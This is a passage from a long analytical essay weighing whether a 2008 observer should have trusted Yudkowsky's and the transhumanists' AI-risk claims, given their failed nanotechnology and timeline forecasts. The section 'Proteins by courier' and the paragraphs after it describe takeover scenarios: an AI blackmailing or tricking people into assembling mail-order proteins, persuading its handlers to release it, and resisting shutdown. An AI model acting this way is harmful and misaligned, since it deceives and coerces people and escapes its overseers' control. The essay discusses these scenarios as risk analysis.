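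Garfinkel replied that Ngo had conflated whether someone is an unusually innovative thinker with whether their probabilities deserve unusual weight. The first person to take a theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas, and they may have been early because they became confident before the evidence justified it. People who doubted the theory and later changed their minds have at least shown that they can be persuaded.

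Ngo then tried to show that the exact discount matters little. Suppose the value of funding some project depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's claims are true. Yudkowsky gives them 90% and everybody else gives them 10%. A cautious donor assumes that Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, which reduces his figure to 45%, and gives the result 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

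The project looks about twice as valuable as it would to someone who ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a decision in such an uncertain field.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that it could matter far more when people choose between causes. If the probability of an AI catastrophe is 99.99%, preventing a pandemic from causing human extinction makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If the probability is 50%, it does so in half of them, which makes the same work 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had only heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%. With 95%, a more cautious guess at Yudkowsky's view, the difference is tenfold, which is still large enough to change how money is divided between causes.

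Ngo responded that donors should divide their resources among several coherent worldviews instead of averaging probabilities one at a time. Shah agreed that this method was reasonable but noted that someone still has to choose the shares. A donor who cuts one adviser's share from 50% to 30% redirects a fifth of the total money.

Garfinkel has the better argument about probabilities, because nothing Ngo said makes an overconfident person's figures trustworthy. But both men were writing in 2022, when, as Garfinkel noted, their community no longer doubted that AI risk deserved serious attention. In 2008, whether it did was the main question, and someone can raise a question worth studying while being badly wrong about dates. Ngo's case for Yudkowsky, however, relied heavily on how many people later came to agree with him, which nobody could have known in 2008. An observer then could only read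 the arguments and judge whether the questions looked good.

### What the record could tell the 2008 observer

The web archives of Yudkowsky's messages to the Extropians date from 2001 and 2002, so a diligent observer in late 2008 could have found nearly everything in the table. Two of the years he had hoped for, 2005 and 2007, had passed without an AI. 2008, the first of the two years he thought most likely, was nearly over without one, and nanotechnology by 2010 looked very improbable. His full range still had 12 years left. But Atkins had already asked for evidence in 2001, and the observer could see that Yudkowsky had been confident with little evidence to show her.

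This was enough to justify giving no special weight to his dates and moving any very high or very low probability he gave toward the middle, whatever the subject. Earlier in 2008 he had called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, "an obvious fact" for anyone who properly understood the relevant physics and probability theory. Commenters on Garfinkel's post cited the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson, who praised the explanation and was sympathetic to the theory but thought Yudkowsky too sure of it. Another commenter, a physicist, considered his confidence justified.

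Discounting the arguments themselves is harder to justify, but Yudkowsky's early record bears on one of them. In 2001 he thought that a few people with the right ideas could build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. In the debate with Hanson, he described much the same scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". He argued that human genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain does not look very complicated compared with an operating system, and that a small change in brain design separates people from chimpanzees. Garfinkel replied that a short program might still need enormous computing power, and that computing power and data had been central to AI progress in the decade before he wrote.

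By 2008, Yudkowsky's own team had spent eight years trying to turn insight into a working AI. Its lack of success should have made observers somewhat more sceptical of his claim that a small project could cause a sudden leap. It is much weaker evidence against a slower change, or one that a large company brings about.

Yudkowsky's early forecasting record provides almost no evidence about whether an intelligent machine would have good goals. His early forecasts did not depend on the view that it might have bad ones, since he once believed that its goals would be good. A reader who distrusts him completely can still ask whether a highly intelligent machine could have a pointless or destructive goal, and nobody's record of predicting dates helps answer that question.

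## Did the AI risk claims depend on the other beliefs?

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted people to build a superhuman AI within ten years, mainly because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world if AI did not come first. A critic who knew that his view of AI had depended on this forecast had reason to wonder whether the later warnings about AI did too. Those warnings might have used claims about nanotechnology as a premise. They might also have been an idea that only transhumanists took seriously, so an observer would want to know whether anyone outside the movement had reached the same conclusion.

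### The race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed finishing a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose these dates as deadlines, not as the most likely dates, after estimating when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's date of 2015 in the *Wired* poll, allowed for later developments, and gave it an even chance of arriving by 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him to move that date to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers in 2040.

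Once assemblers existed, he expected nuclear or nanotechnological war to follow quickly, with a significant chance that nobody would survive. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He thought AI research was easy enough to speed up that it could overcome a ten-year lag behind nanotechnology, but that mind copying could not overcome a thirty-year lag. He also planned for losing the race, in which case some people might survive in space stations, or a group with molecular computers might run a crude AI that made up for its stupidity with speed. He recommended getting to know Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers.

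Yudkowsky's plan to finish an AI by 2010 assumed a race with nanotechnology, so there was no need to hurry if assemblers were impossible or a century away. But the plan treated AI as protection against nanotechnology, not as the threat. Removing nanotechnology therefore weakens the case for building AI quickly and supports proceeding carefully. The plan, like his other forecasts from those years, is still evidence of how confident Yudkowsky was in his early twenties, but it was not a premise of the AI risk claim.

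In his 1996 letter, *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky already described technologies for enhancing intelligence as "far more powerful" than nanotechnology. His view of what a superior intelligence would do changed later. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether such a mind would be helpful or hostile, and treated benevolence as something that engineers had to design. By the end of 2004, he had rejected his earlier belief that benevolence would come automatically. His 2008 chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* described the danger as an AI built without solving the problem of how to make it benevolent.

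In 2008 he still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, but he now required the AI to be Friendly. He reasoned that success with AI would help people handle nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology would make the AI problem worse, because molecular computers would be powerful enough to let people build an AI with less understanding of what they were doing, and would not make its goals any safer.

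Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar argument for speed. Let *a* be the probability that superintelligence destroys humanity, and *n* the probability that nanotechnology does so if it comes first. If a superintelligence that turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology, then

risk if superintelligence comes first = *a*

risk if nanotechnology comes first = *n* + (1 − *n*)*a*

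With *a* at 20% and *n* at 10%, the total risk is 20% if superintelligence comes first and 28% if nanotechnology does, so it is better to have superintelligence first. But if hurrying causes mistakes that raise *a* to 30%, it is better to wait. Bostrom concluded that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but did not discuss how much one aim might have to be sacrificed for the other. If nanotechnology is impossible, *n* is zero and this reason for hurrying disappears, although he thought a superintelligence could also reduce many other risks.

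### Which premises did the five propositions need?

None of the arguments for the five propositions depends on cryonics. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists reviving cryonics patients among the things a superintelligence could probably do. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) mentions cryonics in an aside about whether people now alive would live to see a transformed future. If freezing destroys every memory, the 2003 list loses one benefit. Nanotechnology and dates need a closer look.

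| Proposition | Work done by nanotechnology | Work done by a date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can far exceed human ability | A possible source of faster computers | None |
| The change could be fast | None for growth in intelligence, but a good deal for growth in physical power | None |
| High intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Illustrations only | None |
| Many goals lead to seeking power | Gives a machine a use for almost any matter, including people | None |
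| Work on safety should start early | A deadline in the 1999 plan, but no longer essential by 2008 | Affects how urgent the work is |

On the first proposition, Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would run on one digital computer, a network of them, or brain tissue grown in a laboratory. He claimed only that there was no good reason to think the chance of one arriving within some living people's lifetimes was negligible. This claim is connected to cryonics, because a person who hopes that a computer will run a copy of their brain must believe that a machine can do what a brain does. The AI risk claim requires less, because the machine has to do the work but doesn't have to be conscious or be the same person as anyone.

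A person can reject cryonics and still accept part of the argument for AI risk, as the economist Bryan Caplan did. After he dismissed cryonics, Yudkowsky gave him a list of premises about dangerous AI and asked which ones he denied. The first two are about goals and power, and neither mentions nanotechnology or a date. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found much of the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to judge.

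For the second proposition, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter used an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by piling up uranium and graphite. Whether the reaction sustained itself depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself similarly leads to *k* more. If *k* is below 1, then

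total improvements = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all before the process stops. If *k* is 1.0006, the process never stops, and the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. So a tiny change in the machine's design could make the difference between ordinary progress and an explosion.

The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on assemblers, but it has a weakness of its own. Enrico Fermi, who led the reactor experiment, could calculate that his pile would reach the critical point between its 56th and 57th layers. Nobody could calculate the equivalent point for AI. *k* could also change, and it would fall if machines made the easy improvements first, as Hanson expected people to do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky acknowledged that there had been very little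 attempt to formalize Good's idea, and said the key issue was what a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Someone in 2008 could therefore have doubted an explosion without having any opinion about nanotechnology.

Nanotechnology appears in Yudkowsky's best example for the third proposition, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested that engineers train machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and make that happiness the machines' goal. Yudkowsky answered with a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about army researchers who trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on half of their 100 photographs with tanks and half of their 100 without. It classified the remaining photographs perfectly, but failed when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed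 the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the program had learned to recognise the weather.

Yudkowsky feared that a superintelligence with Hibbard's goal might similarly fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Even if molecular manufacturing is impossible, the machine could make the same mistake by other means, such as printing posters, because the mistake comes from a difference between what the trainers meant and what the program learned. Hibbard replied that the comparison did not apply in general to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Deciding who was right requires knowledge of machine learning rather than chemistry.

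The fourth proposition depends a little more on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wrote in the chapter that an AI need not hate or love you, but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else. A machine would have a use for a human body if it could rearrange any kind of matter, but not if it depended on mines and steelworks. But people also occupy land, use electricity and can turn machines off, so a machine with an unrelated goal could still have reasons to get them out of its way.

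By 2008 Yudkowsky also had an argument for starting safety work early that did not require predicting when AI would arrive. Programmers had spent decades improving methods such as neural networks, whose workings they could not easily inspect. If safety required a different kind of program, they could not simply add safety to a finished machine. Suppose the safety work takes 30 years. It has to start within 20 years if AI is 50 years away, but it can wait 70 years if AI is 100 years away. Someone who doesn't know how long the work will take or when AI will arrive has some reason to begin with inexpensive research.

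### Proteins by courier

An AI begins as a program on a computer, and however clever it is, it needs some way to affect the physical world. This is where nanotechnology mattered most in 2008. Yudkowsky's chapter describes one possible route in detail:

1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design DNA for proteins that do specific jobs.
2. It emails the designs to laboratories that make such molecules to order and deliver them by courier.
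3. It pays, blackmails or tricks somebody into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins form a primitive molecular machine that can follow instructions from outside.
5. This machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

He imagined this might take about a week from the first step. In a week, a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would do more than 19,000 years' worth of human thinking, which he thought might be long enough to find a better plan. He said clearly that the scenario was only something he had thought of.

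The last two steps depend on Drexler's ideas, and an observer who doubted assemblers should have doubted those steps. *For FAI*, a later LessWrong discussion, considered whether relying on nanotechnology weakened the case for Friendly AI. One commenter, who designed new arrangements of atoms for a living, found it hard to believe that only a lack of intelligence prevented people from making an assembler from a few bottles of mail-order chemicals. Moving individual atoms means overcoming large energy barriers, and the equations that govern them become much harder to solve with every extra particle. This is a good objection, and it would apply even if assemblers were possible, because the AI might still need years of experiments to make one.

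What happens if the molecular route fails depends on the alternatives. Let *m* be the probability that this route works, and *o* the probability that at least one other works if it does not:

P(the AI gains enough power) = *m* + (1 − *m*)*o*

If an observer starts with *m* at 50% and *o* at 60%, learning that assemblers are impossible reduces the total from 80% to 60%. If *o* is instead 10%, the total falls from 55% to 10%. An observer who could think of no other route should therefore have become much less confident in the AI risk claim when nanotechnology failed.

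A machine might also have other ways to cause harm. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that even a machine that could communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it. His 2002 paper described how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. He was writing about human terrorists and careless laboratories, but a machine that could design a virus and order its parts would not need an assembler. It might also steal money or break into the computers that control weapons and factories.

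Yudkowsky thought an AI whose first route was blocked would choose another. This is reasonable up to a point, since a more intelligent opponent will probably think of things its victims don't. But if advocates respond to the refutation of every route by saying that a superintelligence would find one nobody has imagined, no evidence could count against their claim. The observer should have based *o* mainly on routes that somebody could describe.

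Removing nanotechnology would also make a takeover slower. *Total Nano Domination*, a 2008 discussion, considered how far nanotechnology would free its owner from outside suppliers by automating much of its own manufacturing. Without nanotechnology, an AI would need power stations, mines and chip factories run by people. If it killed those people too early, it would soon lose its electricity. It might instead have to cooperate for years while people built robots to replace themselves, which would give them more time to notice that something was wrong.

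Yudkowsky assumed the worst as an engineering precaution. He argued that if a design would hurt you when the AI had unlimited power, the design was wrong, however much power the AI actually had. Engineers similarly design bridges to carry far more than the expected load. His rule is not evidence that an AI would have anything like unlimited power, just as a bridge's safety margin is not a forecast of its traffic.

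Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a rough idea of how much the wider case depended on nanotechnology. He ranked sudden ways for humanity to die out from most to least likely, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He also thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25%. If assemblers are impossible, AI moves up to third place and the total would have to fall, but he gave no separate figures from which to calculate by how much.

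### Turing, Wiener and Good

The three best-known early warnings about machines came before Drexler proposed assemblers. In a talk in Manchester in 1951, Turing said that once machines could think, it would probably not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which a society has destroyed its machines for fear of this. These remarks cover the first two propositions, but he did not examine what goals the machines would have.

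Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want. For example, a machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games might win on points but sacrifice the country it was supposed to defend. He added that machines act so much faster than people that people may see the danger too late to stop them. Part of his evidence was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel.

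Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later that machines have no will of their own and only carry out their programmers' intentions. Coming from an expert, this would have reassured anyone who feared that machines might rebel. But Wiener's war machine causes a disaster by following its rules exactly, because those rules were a poor description of what people wanted.

In 1965, Good added the intelligence explosion and the warning about keeping the machine under control. As Yudkowsky points out, Good had worked with Turing, so their views were not entirely independent. Wiener had also met Turing, but his argument about purposes came from game-playing programs and old stories about wishes that go wrong. Together, the three men had reached most of the AI risk claim without help from the transhumanists. The main exception is the proposition about seeking power, which rested mostly on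 the work of Omohundro, an adviser to the Singularity Institute.

Long lists of precedents can exaggerate this support. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who both worked at the Institute, cited discussions of human-level AI and its consequences going back to 1950, but four of these were by Good and two by Turing. People who wanted respectable predecessors also had a motive to cite Wiener and omit Samuel. Famous people hold strange beliefs too. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Turing called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming". An observer who dismissed Yudkowsky because of cryonics but accepted Turing despite telepathy would have been judging them by reputation rather than by the quality of their other beliefs.

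The Institute acknowledged its debt to Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with his 1965 proposal, so an observer should not have counted Good and the Institute as two independent sources for the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### Who was independent by 2000?

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had more influence than anyone else outside the transhumanist movement when he published his essay in *Wired* in 2000. He was a distinguished engineer who wanted people to give up dangerous research instead of racing to finish it. But he traced his worries to a meeting with Kurzweil in 1998, and he took much of the rest of his argument from Drexler and Moravec. He had expected progress in computer chips to end in about 2010, until advances in electronics made from single molecules convinced him that computers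 would be a million times more powerful by 2030. His date for intelligent machines therefore depended on a kind of nanotechnology, although not on assemblers.

Joy was therefore closer to the listener in Goldman's account who hears somebody's reasons and looks for mistakes in them, and was not an independent witness like Wiener. His expertise was in computers, so his agreement is some evidence for the claims about AI but much weaker evidence for those about nanotechnology.

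By then ideas were also moving in the other direction. Bostrom (2001), in a message also called *Existential Risks*, told the Extropians' list that he had presented his paper at the latest Foresight gathering. In the published version he thanked Joy, Hanson, Treder and the philosopher John Leslie, among others. Bostrom (2009) later cited Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance that humanity would not survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees's view that the odds of surviving this century were no better than even. Leslie and Rees were established academics, and an observer in 2008 could have read their books. But their figures covered every kind of disaster, and Leslie's relied partly on a controversial statistical argument that Bostrom rejected. They are evidence that respectable people worried about extinction, but not that those people had separately worked out the danger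 from AI.

Better evidence came from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The 2003 edition of their widely used textbook included a section on the risks of AI that mentioned Good and the singularity and called for more research. They had not discovered the problem independently either, but they were leading experts in AI and did not dismiss the risk. Yudkowsky described their attitude as very much the exception, even though he had an interest in finding allies.

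### From possible to expected

A critic could accept all of this and still object that the same habit of thought produced the beliefs about nanotechnology, cryonics and AI. Somebody notices that no law of physics forbids a machine, calculates what an ideal version could do, and starts to expect it. Scott Aaronson made a criticism of this kind in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), after reading Kurzweil. He granted that people might have molecular robots, superintelligent AI and minds copied into computers in a hundred years, but thought these were "not quite so likely as commonly supposed". If this habit was at fault, the failed nanotechnology forecasts are evidence against the AI claims, even though neither is a premise of the other.

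In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished what is possible from what is expected. He criticised the organisers of the Dartmouth conference for writing that a summer's work *can* produce a significant advance in AI, but would not have objected to *might*. The same distinction is useful for the five propositions, because some of them need to claim only that something might happen.

The claim that machines can far exceed human ability is open to the objection. Supporters of nanotechnology pointed to living cells as proof that molecular machines work, and supporters of AI pointed to brains. But cells cannot build a computer and brains are not superintelligent, so both are much more limited than the machines these supporters had in mind. The case for AI was somewhat stronger in 2008, because computers could already beat the best human chess players, while nobody had built even a crude assembler.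 But chess programs could do little else, so the observer had reason to be less confident that engineers would build everything that physics allows.

The objection is most damaging to the claim about speed. The arguments for an intelligence explosion and for a swarm of assemblers both start with one machine and reach an enormous result by repeating a step many times, and both can fail if the step gets harder or errors accumulate. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate this precisely, yet concluded that sharp jumps in intelligence were "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". A reader who had seen the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology reason from feasibility to near certainty should have been suspicious of that conclusion. The objection does not defeat the weaker claim that a sudden jump was a serious possibility.

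The proposition about goals hardly depends on the habit. It is that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and one coherent example of a brilliant machine with a pointless goal is enough to support it. In 2003 Bostrom changed his example from park benches to paperclips, and added that the machine would resist any attempt to change its goal. Neither example shows that engineers would be likely to build such a machine. Anyone who claimed in 2008 that bad goals were the probable outcome needed evidence about how people would design AI, and there was very little of it.

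Omohundro's argument about power partly resembles Drexler's argument about assemblers. Omohundro worked out what a machine would do if it pursued its goals rationally, much as Drexler had worked out what a factory would do if every part performed as calculated. Real programs might be less consistent, or might have no lasting goals. But unlike an assembler, Omohundro's argument does not require everything to go well, because a machine that pursues its goals clumsily can still resist people who try to turn it off.

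People can sensibly start work early on a risk they don't expect to materialize, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. Szabo's complaint about badly supported probabilities still applies if the preparation is expensive. But the Singularity Institute cost very little to run in 2008, so an observer could think human-level AI was probably a century away and still consider a few researchers worth funding.

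## What did the same community get right?

Drexler forecast a worldwide hypertext system in *Engines of Creation*, and by the end of 2008 most people in rich countries used one. Gamblers were also trading on elections by then, in markets like those Hanson had proposed in *Extropy*. An observer in 2008 who held missed dates against the transhumanists should also have given them credit for their successes. But successes can be cherry-picked as easily as failures, and one of the most impressive came just too late for that observer to count.

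### Seven forecasters in 1995

In 1995 *Extropy* published "Future Forecasts", in which seven people estimated when various technologies would arrive. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index to the magazine, names them as Drexler, Max More, Nick Szabo, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the computer scientist Mark Miller, Stephen Bridge of Alcor, and a futurist who called himself FM-2030. They were asked, among other things, when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and when machines would reproduce themselves by eating asteroids. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) introduced a retrospective in which he graded their answers. FM-2030, whose name reflected his hope of celebrating his hundredth birthday in 2030, died in 2000 and is cryopreserved at Alcor.

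Drexler reportedly did worst of the seven. He is said to have expected that by about 2026 there would be complete molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients, minds copied into computers, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system, none of which has happened.

His errors were connected, however. Drexler expected molecular machines to repair frozen patients and to make space travel cheap, so if assemblers were late, most of the other things would be late too. Suppose he was 80% sure of assemblers by the date and 90% sure of each of the other three if assemblers existed, but thought the others impossible without them. The chance that all four would fail was then simply the 20% chance of no assemblers. Someone who wrongly treated the four as separate forecasts would calculate it as

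0.2 × 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.4%

and would think Drexler had done about 45 times worse than he had. He made one large mistake about assemblers, and the rest mostly followed from it.

One of Drexler's defenders has argued that if all of Drexler's predictions come true in the next thirty years, he was wrong only by a factor of two, which would be mostly a win for such bold predictions. A critic offered to eat a hat if more than one of them comes true by then. The defence is too generous unless other forecasters get the same allowance. Doubling the timeline Good gave in 1965 would move his deadline for an ultraintelligent machine from 2000 to 2035, so his forecast would still be open. Simon's would still have failed, in 2005.

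Judging the whole community by its worst forecaster is as mistaken as judging it by its best. The seven answered separately, and Tabarrok could rank them only because their answers differed. Someone had to come last, and Drexler would have had a one in seven chance of doing so even if all seven had been equally skilled.

The results are also weak evidence about the people who warned about AI. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not among the seven, and Yudkowsky turned 16 that year. Two of the seven, More and Szabo, later criticised claims about the singularity. In any case, Drexler's dates were still about 18 years away at the end of 2008, so the observer could not yet have graded his forecasts.

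### Hypertext, prediction markets and Bitcoin

Drexler did much better with a shorter-term forecast that had a clear outcome. In 1986 he wrote that a global hypertext system, with links that take the reader directly from one document to another, would be available within a decade. Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the World Wide Web at the CERN physics laboratory in 1989, and by 1996 tens of millions of people were using it.

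Ted Nelson had coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s and spent years planning a worldwide system called Xanadu, so an admirer's claim that hardly anyone in 1986 imagined such a thing is an exaggeration. Miller worked on Xanadu, and *Extropy* interviewed him about it in two parts, so Drexler knew people who were trying to build what he predicted. In his foreword to *Engines Of Creation*, Minsky discussed Arthur C. Clarke's problem of predicting more than fifty years ahead, but it is much easier to predict ten years ahead when engineers have already started work.

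The web also lacked the feature that mattered most to Drexler, links from false claims to their refutations, which he hoped would improve public debate. Web links normally work in only one direction, so the reader of a bad article sees no sign that somebody has refuted it elsewhere. Drexler was right about the technology and when it would arrive, but too hopeful about how much it would improve people's reasoning.

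Hanson made a proposal rather than a forecast. In an early issue of *Extropy*, he suggested "idea futures", now called prediction markets. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if a claim turns out to be true and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true can expect to gain 20 cents by buying it. Such purchases push the price up, so it comes to reflect what traders with money at stake believe. Hanson wanted the method to settle scientific and political disputes, because people who had to pay for their errors would be more careful.

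Hanson's article soon inspired a group of former graduate students from the University of Calgary to build a version of the proposed market on the web (Los Angeles Daily News, 1995). Its users could see each claim's highest bid, lowest asking price and last sale price. Hanson had proposed using real money, which he expected to drive out most cranks. He published a paper in 1999 on "decision markets", which estimate what would happen if a government or company chose a particular policy, and another in 2003 on the Policy Analysis Market. The Pentagon funded that project to forecast events in the Middle East, then cancelled it in July 2003 after senators condemned it as betting on terrorism.

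By the end of 2008, an observer could see that Hanson had developed a practical idea early and that others had found it worth building. Gamblers had just used Intrade, an Irish website, to bet on the American presidential election. Hanson could not take all the credit, since the University of Iowa had run a real-money election market in 1988, before his article appeared. Governments and scientists had shown little interest in letting markets settle their disputes.

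Journalists had found it hard to separate this idea from the others around it. The 1995 profile of the Extropians in The Observer mentioned Hanson's market in ideas after the magazine's articles on time travel, wormholes and the physics of immortality, and remarked that readers would "feel the ground shifting". Someone who judged the proposal by the articles printed beside it would have rejected it along with them.

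The third case is Bitcoin. Hal Finney's article "Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash" appeared in *Extropy* in 1993, according to Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2*. Two years later the magazine devoted much of an issue to digital money, then published Szabo's "Smart Contracts", about agreements that software could enforce. In 1998 Wei Dai, another member of the mailing list, described a digital currency called b-money. Szabo worked on a similar scheme, bit gold, and in 2004 Finney built a system of tokens that a computer could create only by doing a calculation that took a lot of computing power.

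They were trying to stop people from spending the same digital coin twice, which is possible because anyone can copy a computer file. A bank can prevent this by keeping a record of who owns each coin, but then everybody has to trust the bank. Bitcoin instead gives every participant a copy of the record. Computers compete to add the next page by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of work. Anyone who wanted to rewrite an old page would have to redo all the work since then faster than everybody else combined.

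Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the Bitcoin paper on October 31, 2008. Tabarrok calls Finney, Szabo and Dai "all three of the likely candidates" for Nakamoto. All three have denied it, and a commenter on *A Double Feature on The Extropians* pointed to a video making the case for a British man instead. Whoever Nakamoto is, the community contributed to Bitcoin, because the paper cites Dai's b-money and Finney helped test the software.

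| Case | The community's part | At the end of 2008 | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global hypertext | Drexler forecast it in 1986 for within ten years | In daily use, though without links to refutations | Little change in how links work |
| Prediction markets | Hanson proposed them for science and politics | Small markets, mostly on elections and other news | Much larger markets, with little effect on science |
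| Digital money without a bank | Dai, Finney and Szabo worked out earlier designs | A two-month-old paper and no coins | The Bitcoin network, from January 2009 |

The 2008 observer could therefore count the first case as a successful forecast and the second as a good idea, but could not yet count the third as a success. At the end of 2008, Bitcoin was another ingenious proposal from people who had discussed digital cash for 15 years without producing any that the public used. It has since become enormously valuable, but people mostly hold it as an investment instead of spending it, and it records every payment publicly, even though the project grew out of a concern for privacy.

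Hypertext, prediction markets and digital cash are all software, which a few people can write and distribute cheaply, whereas assemblers and cryonic revival require long and expensive laboratory work. If the community was better at judging software, its failed forecasts in chemistry and medicine are less relevant to AI. But three cases are far too few to establish this, and the early promises about AI were themselves failed forecasts about software.

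### Why friends and critics can both be right

A community that makes hundreds of predictions will have some striking successes even if its judgment is poor. Suppose two groups each make 500 predictions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 200 right. For either group, a friend could easily list five impressive successes and a critic five embarrassing failures. Even if every item is accurate, a list of five is therefore almost no evidence of which group it describes.

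In a sympathetic account in the Roots of Progress newsletter, Max More said that many ideas people now consider "advanced and prophetic" came up on the Extropians' mailing list in the early 1990s. Critics choose their examples selectively too, and Garfinkel admitted doing so when he listed Yudkowsky's errors in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

Hindsight also makes the community's record harder to judge, because readers notice the old discussions that matter to them now. Tabarrok read the mailing list's archive and was "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk its members had covered by 1996. They deserve some credit for raising these questions early, but this doesn't show how many other questions they raised that turned out not to matter.

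The contents of *Extropy* give a rough idea of the range of topics the community discussed. In its 17 issues, the magazine ran a seven-part series on "neurocomputing", much of it about artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. It also published articles on ocean colonisation, wormhole warfare, melatonin and whether monogamy makes sense. A reader today could cite the neural networks to call the editors far-sighted or the wormholes to call them cranks. Most of the articles were not predictions, so even a complete list of them could not be scored for accuracy.

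Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing whom to grade before they know the results. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* describes one attempt, a review of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were chosen because they were famous for entertaining fiction, not for being right, and without a search for better or worse examples. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* graded futurists from a list someone else had made. Luu concluded that the accurate ones had dug deeply into the details of a subject, which would be a better reason to trust an AI forecaster than success in another field.

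Nobody has scored the Extropians' predictions this way, although their mailing list's archive survives. A researcher could read a random sample of the messages instead of all of them. If one message in fifty contained a checkable prediction, a sample of 5,000 messages would supply about 100 predictions, enough to estimate the success rate to within about ten percentage points. As with Kurzweil's scores, the result would mean little without some idea of how hard the predictions were. One critic raised the same problem when Drexler's admirers credited him with foreseeing that there would be millions of AI systems instead of one.

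### The correct contrarian cluster

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky went beyond claiming credit for successful forecasts and proposed inferring good judgment from unpopular beliefs. He suggested that some people generally tend to disagree with the majority, so someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. But some people reach unpopular views by thinking carefully, and he asked how to find these "correct contrarians".

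His answer was to use a few disputed questions as anchors, meaning questions whose answers he considered certain. He chose three:

- God does not exist.
- The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.
- Philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without any conscious experience, are not possible.

He then imagined asking ten thousand educated people about these and many other unpopular views. If those who got the anchors right were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in, say, cold fusion, he would take cold fusion more seriously. He also suggested checking whether economists who accept many-worlds forecast the economy differently from those who reject it. He did not count cryonics as an anchor, because it depends on guesses about society and on people's values. But he thought readers were using roughly this method when they noticed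 that many clever people gave cryonics a better chance than the public did.

This is the same inference as guilt by association, except that it raises a person's credibility instead of lowering it. In both cases, an observer learns that someone holds a certain belief, revises the odds that the person is reliable, and uses the result to judge a different claim.

In the earlier example, a community's reliability on speculative technology is one half, and its word raises the probability of a claim from 10% to 17%. If reliable people are twice as likely as unreliable ones to hold B, the community's reliability rises to two thirds and the claim's probability to 21%. If they are half as likely, its reliability falls to one third and the claim's probability to 14%. Both calculations use the same reasoning, so neither a transhumanist nor a critic can accept the one that helps their case and dismiss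 the other as a fallacy. Both people need a reason to think that judgment about B carries over to the claim in question.

The result depends on who chooses the anchors. A physicist who rejects many-worlds would run the same survey and identify different people as the correct contrarians. Yudkowsky was grading other people's judgment by whether they agreed with him, which is the difficulty Elga's example of Ann and Beth raised. Many-worlds is an especially awkward anchor because, as one commenter noted, the interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions. No ordinary experiment can show who was right, whereas in Goldman's example an eclipse can confirm the astronomer's prediction.

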